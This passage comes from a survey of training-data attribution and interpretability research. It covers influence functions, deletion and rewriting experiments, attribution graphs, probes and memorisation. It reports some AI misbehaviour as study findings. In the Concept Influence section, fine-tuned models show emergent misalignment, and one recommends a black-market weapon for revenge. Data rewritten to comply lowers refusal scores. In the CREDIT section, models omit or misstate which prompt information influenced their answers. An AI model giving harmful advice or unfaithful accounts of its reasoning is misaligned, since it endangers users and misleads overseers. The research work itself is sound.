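Under these fixed conditions, the older methods do very badly. In Ilyas and Engstrom's fine-tuning experiment with Gemma-2B, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97 when 1% of the data was removed, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. For a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and existing methods scored 0.25. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, since they try to predict the average over many runs and this test measures how well they predict one particular run. MAGIC's own score falls when 20% of the data is removed, because the effect of a large deletion isn't the sum of the effects of removing each example.

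*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) also casts doubt on influence functions. It reports tests on several tasks and suggests that earlier successes probably came from the particular cases researchers chose to study.

Defenders reply that the repaired formula estimates a different quantity that can still be useful: how the finished model would shift, while staying close to its present outputs, if one example counted slightly more. Researchers call this the proximal Bregman response. They then have to check in each case whether it is a good enough guide to retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how a 67-million-parameter model learns grammar, trained 270 models with different groups of sentences removed to validate its use of influence scores. The paper warns that even this check does not mean the scores predict the size of an effect.

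Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, study how a document changes the whole distribution of results across random training runs. Suppose every model trained with a certain document gives "Canberra" a probability of 80%, while without it half of the runs end at 60% and half at 100%. A method that predicts averages would find no effect because the average is the same, even though the document made the results consistent. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also show that influence functions follow from this approach as a limiting case of differentiating through training, without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. This answers the theoretical objection to the formula, but a particular approximation of the Hessian can still be inaccurate.

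The most convincing reply is that methods which follow the training run work much better, as MAGIC's scores show. But each query takes MAGIC three to five times as much computation as training the model did. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by handling queries together. One backward calculation on a weighted sum of several queries' losses gives the same weighted sum of their influence scores. If many queries depend on the training data in similar ways, a few well-chosen sums contain most of the information, and the method can approximate each query's scores by combining them.

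The best sums depend on the purpose. Concentrating on the queries with the largest influences recovers the scores themselves most accurately, while giving every query the same importance produces a high LDS. Chen and colleagues offer a separate algorithm for each purpose, and both did better than the available alternatives on a 92-million-parameter language model, which is tiny compared with commercial models.

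### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting influential examples

A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to know whether changing the influential examples works. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using four open-weight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They targeted one behaviour, admitting that a question has no known answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and selected the 2.5% that should strengthen the behaviour most ("helpful") and the 2.5% that should weaken it most ("harmful"). They deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their responses, and trained again with the data in the same order.

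Deleting or doubling the examples had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and worked no better than doing the same to random examples. Rewriting the examples was more effective. One of the "harmful" examples asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original response confidently compares them. When Luo and colleagues replaced such responses with admissions of ignorance, the models declined to answer unanswerable questions more often. When they rewrote responses to give an answer, the models declined less often. Rewriting random examples had much smaller effects.

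They repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests in OLMo2-7B. The table shows the model's safety score on HarmBench, a collection of such requests. Without any change, the score was 0.841.

| Change to the examples | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
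| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

According to the estimates, doubling the weight of the "helpful" examples should have raised the score, and doubling the weight of the "harmful" ones should have lowered it. The opposite happened both times, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Rewriting the "helpful" examples to comply did far more damage than rewriting random ones. But on another set of harmful requests, the two rewrites did almost equal damage (0.334 and 0.346), so the choice of examples doesn't always matter.

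As a side effect, rewriting the "helpful" examples as refusals lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless prompts, from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive refusal, but that can't be the whole explanation, because rewriting the same examples to comply also lowered the score to 0.252.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting examples doesn't test the influence formula, which predicts only what happens when the original example is given more or less weight. Their result suggests that influence scores can find examples relevant to a behaviour even where they can't predict the effect of removing them.

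Other attempts at deletion have also been disappointing. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* that removing the fine-tuning data associated with a behaviour often barely changed OLMo models. They tried many standard attribution methods on behaviours that included bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. A commenter on their post disputed the bold formatting result. In a quick replication that the commenter cautioned could be wrong, removing bold type from the right examples did help, and the gap between the models before and after fine-tuning was smaller than reported.

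Deleting whole documents may also be too crude. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* discusses an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores reflected common function words and odd tokens in harmless text as well as toxic passages. When the researchers instead penalised the most suspicious 2% of tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level in models with up to 1 billion parameters.

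*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* takes this as a model for how to use attribution. A ranking of documents is useful only for the training run it came from, whereas a property that explains why the documents mattered can be tested on new data and turned into a filter that takes little compute to run. The paper proposes comparing such filters with ordinary ones, such as classifiers, using the same total compute, including the compute spent discovering the property. It concedes that its position fails if the filters derived from attribution don't do better. It reports no experiments of its own. In DATE-LM, an educational-value classifier beat Grad-Sim with a tenth of the compute, which suggests that ordinary filters could be hard to beat.

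### What influential text looks like

Researchers have also used influence estimates to make claims about how models learn. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues reported that the most influential text shares fewer words with the query in larger models than in smaller ones, so influence seemed to become more abstract as models grew. In 2024, Ruis and colleagues studied models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and concluded that documents that demonstrate a procedure, such as a way of solving a type of equation, matter for reasoning questions. The same year, Chang and colleagues found that the documents that state a fact are often not the most influential ones for that fact.

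These claims came from rankings that nobody had checked by retraining at that scale. Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled check on much smaller models. They trained one model on all the data and a second without any of the sentences that had a certain property. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so they knew the removed sentences mattered for those questions. A good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

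They tested four grammatical patterns and a large set of facts on GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. To isolate the property being tested, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on a wrong version of the statement, such as "The boy hurt herself", from its influence on the correct one. The table shows the best result from three influence methods, measured as the share of the top ten training sentences that had the property.

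| Property | Correct sentences in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" ("There are few cars") | up to 86% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | up to 51% |
| Words that need a negative ("not … anymore") | up to 51% |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | up to 30% |
| Facts, trained on a general corpus | up to 35% |
| Facts, trained on Wikipedia | up to 26% |

BM25 found sentences with the right reflexive every time, just by matching the word "himself". It equalled the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on the other tests. K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction, was the most consistent influence method, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest.

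The sentences that counted as wrong were often indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but a model can learn from it that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. For reflexives, the share of such indirect evidence grew with the amount of training, which fits the claim about abstraction. But the models in this test were far smaller than the largest in the 2023 study, which had 52 billion parameters.

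The claim about facts has held up better. In the Wikipedia models, only 19% of the most influential sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. A model can apparently learn that "Paris" is a likely answer to questions about capitals without reading the fact in a sentence. With the sentences removed, the second Wikipedia model got 261 facts wrong that the first had got right. But it also got some right that the first had got wrong, so its accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia supports fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. For example, with Warsaw gone from much of the text, the model could answer "Prague" instead of "Warsaw" for the capital of the Czech Republic.

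Part of the finding may be an artefact of the methods, though. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues think these fragments rank so high because all gradients were scaled to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text more weight. Yu and colleagues' work suggests another cause, since the ordinary loss gives very little weight to the token that states a well-learned fact.

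There is no comparable retraining test for the claim about reasoning. A later tracing study, cited in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, found a similar contrast between knowledge, where the support looks like memorisation, and reasoning, where it looks like generalisation. Sindlinger and colleagues report that for Ruis and colleagues' factual questions, supporting documents were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

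### Tracing a behaviour instead of an answer

All these methods start from a particular output. Someone who wants to know why a model has become malicious has no single output to start from, and the wording of any one answer can mislead the search. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a feature, which is a direction in the model's hidden states that corresponds to a recognisable concept.

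Kowal and colleagues' test case is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes or harmful medical advice, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. When asked how to get revenge, one of Kowal and colleagues' models, which had been fine-tuned on offensive opinions, recommended a weapon from the black market. Its answer also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions mostly pointed to training text about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence pointed to text about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

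The method changes one part of the influence formula. It replaces the gradient of the loss on the query with the gradient of the feature's strength. Apart from the sign, the score of a training example *z* is

∇(*v* · *a*(*x*))ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

where *a*(*x*) is the hidden state for a test prompt *x* at a chosen layer and *v* is the direction of the feature, for example "evil". The dot product *v* · *a*(*x*) measures how strongly the feature is present. An example scores highly if training on it would make the model's state more "evil" on that prompt.

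This is no faster than an ordinary influence function, because it still needs the Hessian and a gradient for every example. Kowal and colleagues show that two faster methods are rough approximations of it. Projection Difference takes the hidden state for the response in the training example, subtracts the hidden state for the response the model would have written, and measures how far the difference extends along *v*. Vector Filter skips the subtraction. Suppose the training response scores 3.0 for "evil" and the model's own response would score 2.9. Vector Filter gives the example a high score of 3.0, but Projection Difference gives it only 0.1, because the example teaches the model almost nothing new.

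| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 seconds |
| Projection Difference | 142 seconds |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |

The times for the last two leave out the work of approximating the Hessian.

To measure accuracy, Kowal and colleagues built four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on them. They then removed the examples that each method ranked highest, trained again, and had another language model rate the retrained models for "evil" from 0 to 100. Removing the examples lowered the score substantially in every case, and Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the highest-ranked 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on everything. For insecure code, the score was about 1 after training on the full dataset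 and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

Filtering worked here, although it mostly failed in Rosser and Lee's experiments. One likely reason is that half of each dataset here was bad by design, while a habit such as bold formatting may come from examples throughout the fine-tuning data and from pretraining.

The methods that need less compute failed when the training data had little to do with the behaviour. They beat ordinary influence functions on medical advice and opinions, which are close to the questions used to test for "evil". But on school mathematics problems with faulty solutions, Vector Filter sometimes couldn't identify the harmful examples. A wrong calculation doesn't look evil, so its harm may not be detectable from the hidden state without working out how training on it would change the model.

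Vector Filter, the method that needs the least computation, did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter ranked safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but raised the "evil" score only to 0.8. Concept Influence was slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on very small selections and better once the selection exceeded 10% of the data. All these "evil" scores are close to zero on a 100-point scale, so the experiment is better evidence of how little data the model needed than of how well these methods prevent serious harm.

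## How does a model use what it learned when it answers?

Researchers study how a model arrives at an answer by examining and changing its hidden states while it processes a prompt. This requires access to the model's weights, but not to its training text.

### How a model recalls a fact

To complete the prompt "Australia's capital is the city of", the model computes the next token from the hidden state at the last word, "of", but the country's name is several tokens earlier. In 2023, Geva and colleagues described how information gets from the country's name to the last word.

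In the early layers, the hidden state at the country's name comes to represent the country. If the name has several tokens, as "New Zealand" does, attention combines them at the last one. Feed-forward layers then add attributes of the country, such as its continent, currency and capital, to this hidden state. They add many attributes because attention can't use later tokens, so the hidden state at "Australia" has no information about which attribute the rest of the prompt will call for. In later layers, the hidden state at "of" reflects the word "capital". Attention at this position copies the matching attribute from the hidden state at the country's name, which raises the logit for "Canberra".

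The idea that feed-forward layers look up attributes goes back to 2021, when Geva and colleagues proposed that these layers work like a memory made of keys and values. If *h* is the hidden state, the layer computes

output = *f*(*k*₁ · *h*) *v*₁ + … + *f*(*k*ₘ · *h*) *v*ₘ

Each key *k* is a row of the layer's first matrix, each value *v* is a column of the second, and *f* is the nonlinear function between them. Suppose one key has a dot product of 3 with the hidden state for Australia, and each unit of its value raises the logit for "Canberra" by 0.5. The layer then adds 1.5 to that logit. A key for Austria might have a dot product of −2, which *f* turns into zero, so its value adds nothing. Geva and colleagues collected the training passages that activated individual keys most strongly, and human readers found recurring patterns in them, mostly of wording in the lower layers and of meaning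 in the upper ones.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) summarises later research as showing that no single weight holds a fact and that recall varies with the language and wording of the question.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to look for the layers that matter most. The method runs the model three times. The first run is normal, and in the second the experimenter adds random noise to the subject's tokens so that they no longer identify the country. The third run keeps the noise but restores one hidden state to its value from the normal run. Suppose the probability of "Canberra" is 80% in the normal run, 5% with noise, and 50% after restoring the state at "Australia" in layer 15. Restoring that one state recovered 45 of the 75 lost percentage points. Meng and colleagues found large effects in the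 middle layers at the subject's last token, and concluded that the feed-forward layers there are important for recalling facts. They then changed the weights of one such layer to make the model state a different fact.

The edits worked, but this doesn't show that tracing had found the right place. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that tracing results are almost no help in predicting which layer is best to edit. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. If restoring a state recovers the answer, the information passing through that state is enough to produce it, but that information may have entered in several earlier layers. An edit only has to override the old answer at some point before the output.

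### Attribution graphs

Causal tracing measures how important a hidden state is but does not show what it represents. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced a method that tries to show both the concepts a model represents and the connections between them. *Circuit Tracing* describes how the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the model's computation for one prompt.

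The method starts by replacing the feed-forward layers, because a single key in them often responds to several unrelated things. The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that learns to imitate the layers' outputs using a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

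imitated output at layer *m* = sum over layers *l* ≤ *m* of (active features at layer *l* × their output directions for layer *m*)

Researchers then interpret each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to Texas, and another might make the model more likely to name a capital.

The imitation is imperfect, so the researchers adjust it for the prompt they want to study. They run the original model on the prompt, copy its attention patterns and scaling factors, and hold these fixed. They also add an error term at each token and layer, equal to the difference between the original model's output there and the imitation's. The adjusted model gives exactly the same result as the original on this prompt.

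With attention and scaling fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

direct effect = (activation of the first feature) × (strength of the connection)

A program computes these effects between all the active features, input tokens, error terms and output logits, and the effects form the links in the graph. The free software package *circuit-tracer* does this for any model that already has transcoders.

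In the best-known example, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article about the research, the graph shows that the model first determined that Dallas is in Texas, then combined "Texas" with "say a capital" to reach "Austin". The invented numbers below show why the model needs both.

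| Possible answer | Added by "Texas" | Added by "say a capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Houston | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sacramento | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If this account is right, replacing "Texas" with "California" should give Sacramento a total of 5 and Austin only 2. The researchers made this replacement inside the real model, and it answered "Sacramento". Such tests are needed because the graph comes from the imitation, which could reach the same answer as the model by a different route. In another test, the researchers replaced the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym", and the model completed "the opposite of small is" with "little".

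Even a graph that passes these tests leaves much of the computation unexplained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the adjusted model matches the original exactly only because the error terms contain everything the transcoder missed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when the transcoder's output replaces the original activations without these error terms, the model's top prediction stays the same on only about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large public collection of training text.

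The method also doesn't explain attention, because it copies the attention patterns from the original model. A graph can show that information about Texas moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the model attended to "Dallas" from there. This is a serious gap for factual recall, because attention picks out the attribute that answers the question. Each graph also covers only one prompt, and the model might use different features if the prompt were worded differently.

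### What a model can report and reason with

The hidden state at any position contains far more than the model's next word, and researchers have tried to work out which parts the model can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., published by Anthropic in July 2026) studied this in several Claude models.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, turns a hidden state into a list of words that it makes the model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the hidden state *h* at one position changes the final layer at that position and all later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts to obtain a matrix *J*. The lens then gives

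word scores = softmax(*W* × norm(*J h*))

where *W* is the model's own matrix for computing logits, norm is its usual rescaling, and softmax is the formula that turns logits into probabilities. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and treats every layer as if it were the last. Averaging over many prompts separates what a hidden state generally makes the model likely to say from its effect in one particular text.

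For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped how strongly the hidden state pointed in the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving the rest unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 two-step factual questions, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

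The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", which would make the result trivial. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer at different depths. Swapping the concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a gap of about 17% of the model's layers, so the model apparently used the concept before it had computed the answer.

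They also tested whether different questions draw on the same representation of a fact's subject. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the capital, language and continent in the model's answers. But in 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It failed most often when the original concept was only weakly visible in the lens. Swaps of number words worked especially badly, either because the model calculates with small numbers in some other way or because the lens uses the wrong directions for them.

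Some information affects a model's output but isn't available to it for answering questions about the text. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced the representation of "Spanish" in its hidden states with that of "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must have another representation of the language, unaffected by the swap, that controls which language it writes in.

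A broader test removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. With the widest range, accuracy on the two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions and on finding an answer in a supplied passage. On mathematics problems, performance fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately.

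These results don't make clear how a model answers a simple question, such as what the capital of Australia is. Gurnee and colleagues list one-step factual recall among the automatic processes that don't need these directions. But removing the directions also lowered Sonnet 4.5's score on the trivia test TriviaQA well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. One possible reason is that trivia questions often describe their subject indirectly, so answering them takes more than one step. Another is that choosing from a list is easier than producing a name.

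The directions account for less than 10% of the variation in the hidden states, so the lens misses most of what the model represents. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the work an important step towards interpreting language models in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They think the estimate of about 25 active directions at a time overstates the number of separate ideas, because many of the corresponding words are near-synonyms or describe the same thing. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

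### Did the answer come from memory or from a document?

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering. If a retrieved page lists Canberra as Australia's capital, the answer looks the same whether the model copied the name from the page or used what it learned in training.

One way to find out is to remove the page and ask again. If the answer changes, it depended on the page. If it stays the same, the model could have answered from memory, but it may still have copied the name when the page was there. Changing the page to say "Perth" gives a more direct comparison, because the model can give only one of the two names. But the page then conflicts with the model's memory, and a model may handle such a page differently from one that agrees with what it learned.

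Brink and colleagues avoided such conflicts by building examples with only one source available. They took passages from Wikipedia and tested in three ways whether a model could name a person, place or other entity without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in and deleted a different name. Each prompt ended with a cue such as "The [description] is called". This gave them between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

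They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states. It takes a weighted average *h* of the hidden states from all layers and computes

probability that the answer came from memory = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *σ* converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and training sets *w*, *b* and the weights of the average. On new examples, the probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 when it read the first token of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 when it read the last token of the name. (This score, macro-F1, gives both sources equal importance, and 1 is perfect.) Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording gave away some of the answers but far from all.

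The probe also classified 92% to 99% of examples correctly on two other sets of questions. Every question in one set came with a passage containing an unfamiliar answer, and the questions in the other set had no passage. A classifier that only detected whether a passage was present would have done well on both. Brink and colleagues therefore paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory.

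The probe's score dropped sharply, to 0.724, when the irrelevant passage happened to contain the right answer. A more complex probe with an extra layer fell to 0.541, close to guessing. The probes' training data probably explains this. The passage contained the name in every example that the model answered from the passage, and in none that it answered from memory, so a probe can learn to detect a repeated name instead of where the name came from.

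When both memory and the passage could supply the answer, the probe attributed 87% of the answers to the passage. Brink and colleagues conclude that models tend to use the passage rather than memory in such cases. The figure is weak evidence for this conclusion because nobody knows the true source of these answers, and the decoy test shows that the probe is least reliable when the passage contains the answer.

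Even a reliable probe wouldn't show users whether an answer is correct. Brink and colleagues found that answers were up to about 70% more likely to be wrong when a model used an irrelevant passage instead of its memory, but only about 30% more likely when it used its memory even though the answer was in the passage. Many answers from the right source were also wrong.

The other probing study of 2026 asks whether a model reacts differently to a document it saw in training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, ran nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with and without a passage in the prompt. For selected layers, they computed

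shift = (hidden state with the passage − hidden state without it) · *v*

where *v* is the direction in which these differences vary most. A classifier then used the shifts to predict whether the passage was in the training data. The researchers measured its accuracy as the probability that it ranks a random training passage above a random other passage, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Dataset | Score |
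|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 and after February 2018) | 0.71 to 0.95 |
| BookMIA (books inside and outside Books3) | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| MIMIR (Wikipedia passages from the Pile) | 0.48 to 0.55 |

The signal disappears on MIMIR. Yu, Xing and colleagues attribute this to a difference in sources between the passages inside and outside the training data. That explanation is hard to accept, because such a difference should make the two groups easier to separate. The method does well on BookMIA, where the books also come from different collections.

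The classifier may have scored highly on WikiMIA simply by learning to tell older text from newer text. All nine models appeared in 2024, and their developers presumably trained them on Wikipedia text from after 2018 too. If so, the models had seen many of the supposedly new passages. Choosing new passages on similar topics changed the scores only slightly, but the older and newer passages still differed in date.

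Yu, Xing and colleagues say that their method can't show which source a particular answer used. A model may have seen a page in training and still copy the answer from the prompt. For a single important answer, removing the document and asking again is a more dependable test.

### Can a model say what it relied on?

A model's own explanation of how it reached an answer is the easiest to get but can be wrong, because the computation that generates the explanation can differ from the one that produced the answer. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier Anthropic research in which a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them.

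In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether models can correctly report the influence of information in the prompt. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and adds "I think it's Sydney", and the model answers "Sydney". The researchers removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. If the model gave the suggested answer at most once, they counted the suggestion as influential. If it gave that answer at least three times, or hadn't adopted the suggestion in the first place, they counted the suggestion as not influential. They discarded the remaining cases, in which the model gave the suggested answer twice.

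A model can make two kinds of mistake. An omission is a failure to mention an influential suggestion, and a false attribution credits a suggestion that made no difference. Zhou and colleagues combined the two rates:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false attribution rate) / 2

A model scores 0.5 if it always credits the suggestion, never credits it, or guesses at random. Eleven commercial and other leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them mentioned a suggestion that had influenced their answer in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini mentioned such suggestions in 71% of cases, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

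Zhou and colleagues then developed a training method, CREDIT, that uses the results of the removal test as labels. They had each model answer questions and end with a line stating what it relied on. They kept the reasoning and the answer, replaced the last line with a statement that was correct according to the test, and fine-tuned the model on the edited responses. The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, outputs of software tools and answers from another AI model. The table gives the results for user suggestions on new questions.

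| Model | Omissions, before → after | False attributions, before → after | Balanced accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% | 0.49 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% | 0.60 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% | 0.62 → 0.85 |

After training, the models still falsely credited 12% to 20% of the suggestions that had made no difference, and for two of the four models this rate was higher than before training. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 cases in which Qwen3-8B falsely credited information of various kinds. In 48 of them, the information agreed with an answer the model would have given anyway.

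The overall scores make the task look easier than it is. A rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores 0.76 to 0.89 without any training, because models rarely give a particular wrong answer unless someone suggests it. This rule doesn't help a user, who can already see whether the two match. When only answers that match the suggestion are counted, the rule scores 0.5, while the three models tested score 0.69 to 0.82 after CREDIT training. So the training teaches the models something about when their answers depend on a suggestion, but they make many more mistakes in the cases where a user needs that information.

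Training a model to admit an influence in its reasoning didn't help it do so in its final statement. After this training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy reached 0.74 in its reasoning, which users don't see, but only 0.50 in its final statement. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting other influences. Its accuracy on tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53 because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. Even the full training hardly improved its reports about notes in the system prompt.

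Accurate statements don't prove that a model can observe its own computation. It might have learned to estimate from the question whether it would have known the answer, and Zhou and colleagues make no claim about introspection. The statements also cover only information in the prompt. If a model correctly states that it relied on nothing in the prompt, its answer came from its weights, but the user doesn't learn which training documents it came from. To get labels for training documents with the same method, developers would have to retrain the model without each one. They can also try to teach a model to cite sources during pretraining.

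### Tracing an internal unit back to training data

An attribution graph might show that a "Texas" feature contributed to an answer, and an influence function might find training documents that contributed to the same answer. Neither method shows whether those documents created the feature. Researchers can look for this connection by applying the influence function to the feature instead of the answer, much as Kowal and colleagues did for the concept "evil" with Concept Influence.

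*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traces the interpretable units inside a language model to their origins in the training data. ExPLAIND, a method from 2025, uses one calculation to divide a model's behaviour among its training examples, its components and the steps of training.

Such a connection needs more evidence than a ranking of documents. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* calls for a separately validated account that links the data, the model's internal representations and its behaviour. For the Texas example, researchers would have to remove the highest-ranked documents, retrain the model, and show that the feature weakened and that answers depending on it changed. They would also have to show that removing random documents had no such effect.

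This comparison is harder than an ordinary retraining test, which only compares outputs, such as the probability of "Austin", between two models. The second model may represent Texas with a different direction or spread it over several features, so the researchers would first have to establish which features in the two models correspond. Otherwise they could conclude that the missing documents had created a feature when the second model has it too but represents it differently.

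## Can memorised text be located inside a current transformer?

A model that can recite a page of a novel must hold information about that page in its weights. If researchers could find the weights responsible, a developer could delete the page without retraining the model, and an auditor might learn where the page came from. These two goals have different requirements. Deletion requires a set of weights whose removal stops the model from reciting the page under any prompt and leaves its other memories and abilities intact. Tracing requires something in those weights that identifies the original document. A developer could therefore delete a poem without knowing whether the model learned it from an anthology or a fan site. Searching the training text could find the anthology, but it wouldn't show which weights hold the poem.

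Nearly all the research on location concerns deletion.

### Looking for the neurons behind one passage

A neuron in a feed-forward layer is one key and its value. Several methods rank neurons by how much they contribute to a given passage. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) tested such methods on GPT-2 and Pythia models in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They planted new information in a small set of weights and checked whether each method could find those weights. They also took passages that the models had memorised in pretraining, switched off the neurons that each method selected, and measured how much less of the passage the model could reproduce.

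When researchers plant a passage in a few chosen weights, they know which weights a method should find, but ordinary training may not store a passage in so few. The deletion test uses passages the model memorised during ordinary training, so nobody knows which neurons a method should find. The methods can identify neurons that contribute to a memorised passage, but removing those neurons often affects other memorised passages too, according to the summary in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025).

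### Stopping recitation in general

Other researchers look for parts of the model that all recitation needs. In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) altered the attention step in one layer at a time so that each position could read only its own hidden state, not those of earlier positions. They tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, using 15,000 memorised passages for each family. In the smaller, 24-layer GPT-Neo model, altering a single layer in the last quarter greatly reduced recitation and hardly changed scores on standard benchmarks. Altering an early layer also stopped recitation, but the model then wrote gibberish. The larger the Pythia model, the less the change reduced recitation.

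Good benchmark scores are weak evidence that altering a model has not harmed it. With its first layer altered, the model sometimes scored well but could not write a coherent sentence. Several of these benchmarks only require the model to choose between given answers.

*Guess or Recall?* (2025) also studies only attention, but less directly. It trains classifiers on the attention weights of Pythia models, then analyses the classifiers to see which parts of the model matter.

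Eichin and colleagues split the change in a passage's loss among the model's weights as well as among training examples, and their results suggest that memorised text is located in the lower layers. They ranked the weights of Pythia-1B, excluding the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into the first hidden states), by how much each had helped to lower the loss on 64 memorised passages. When they set the top 0.002% to zero, fewer than 20,000 weights, the model no longer recited any of the passages exactly, and its loss on other text rose by less than 0.1.

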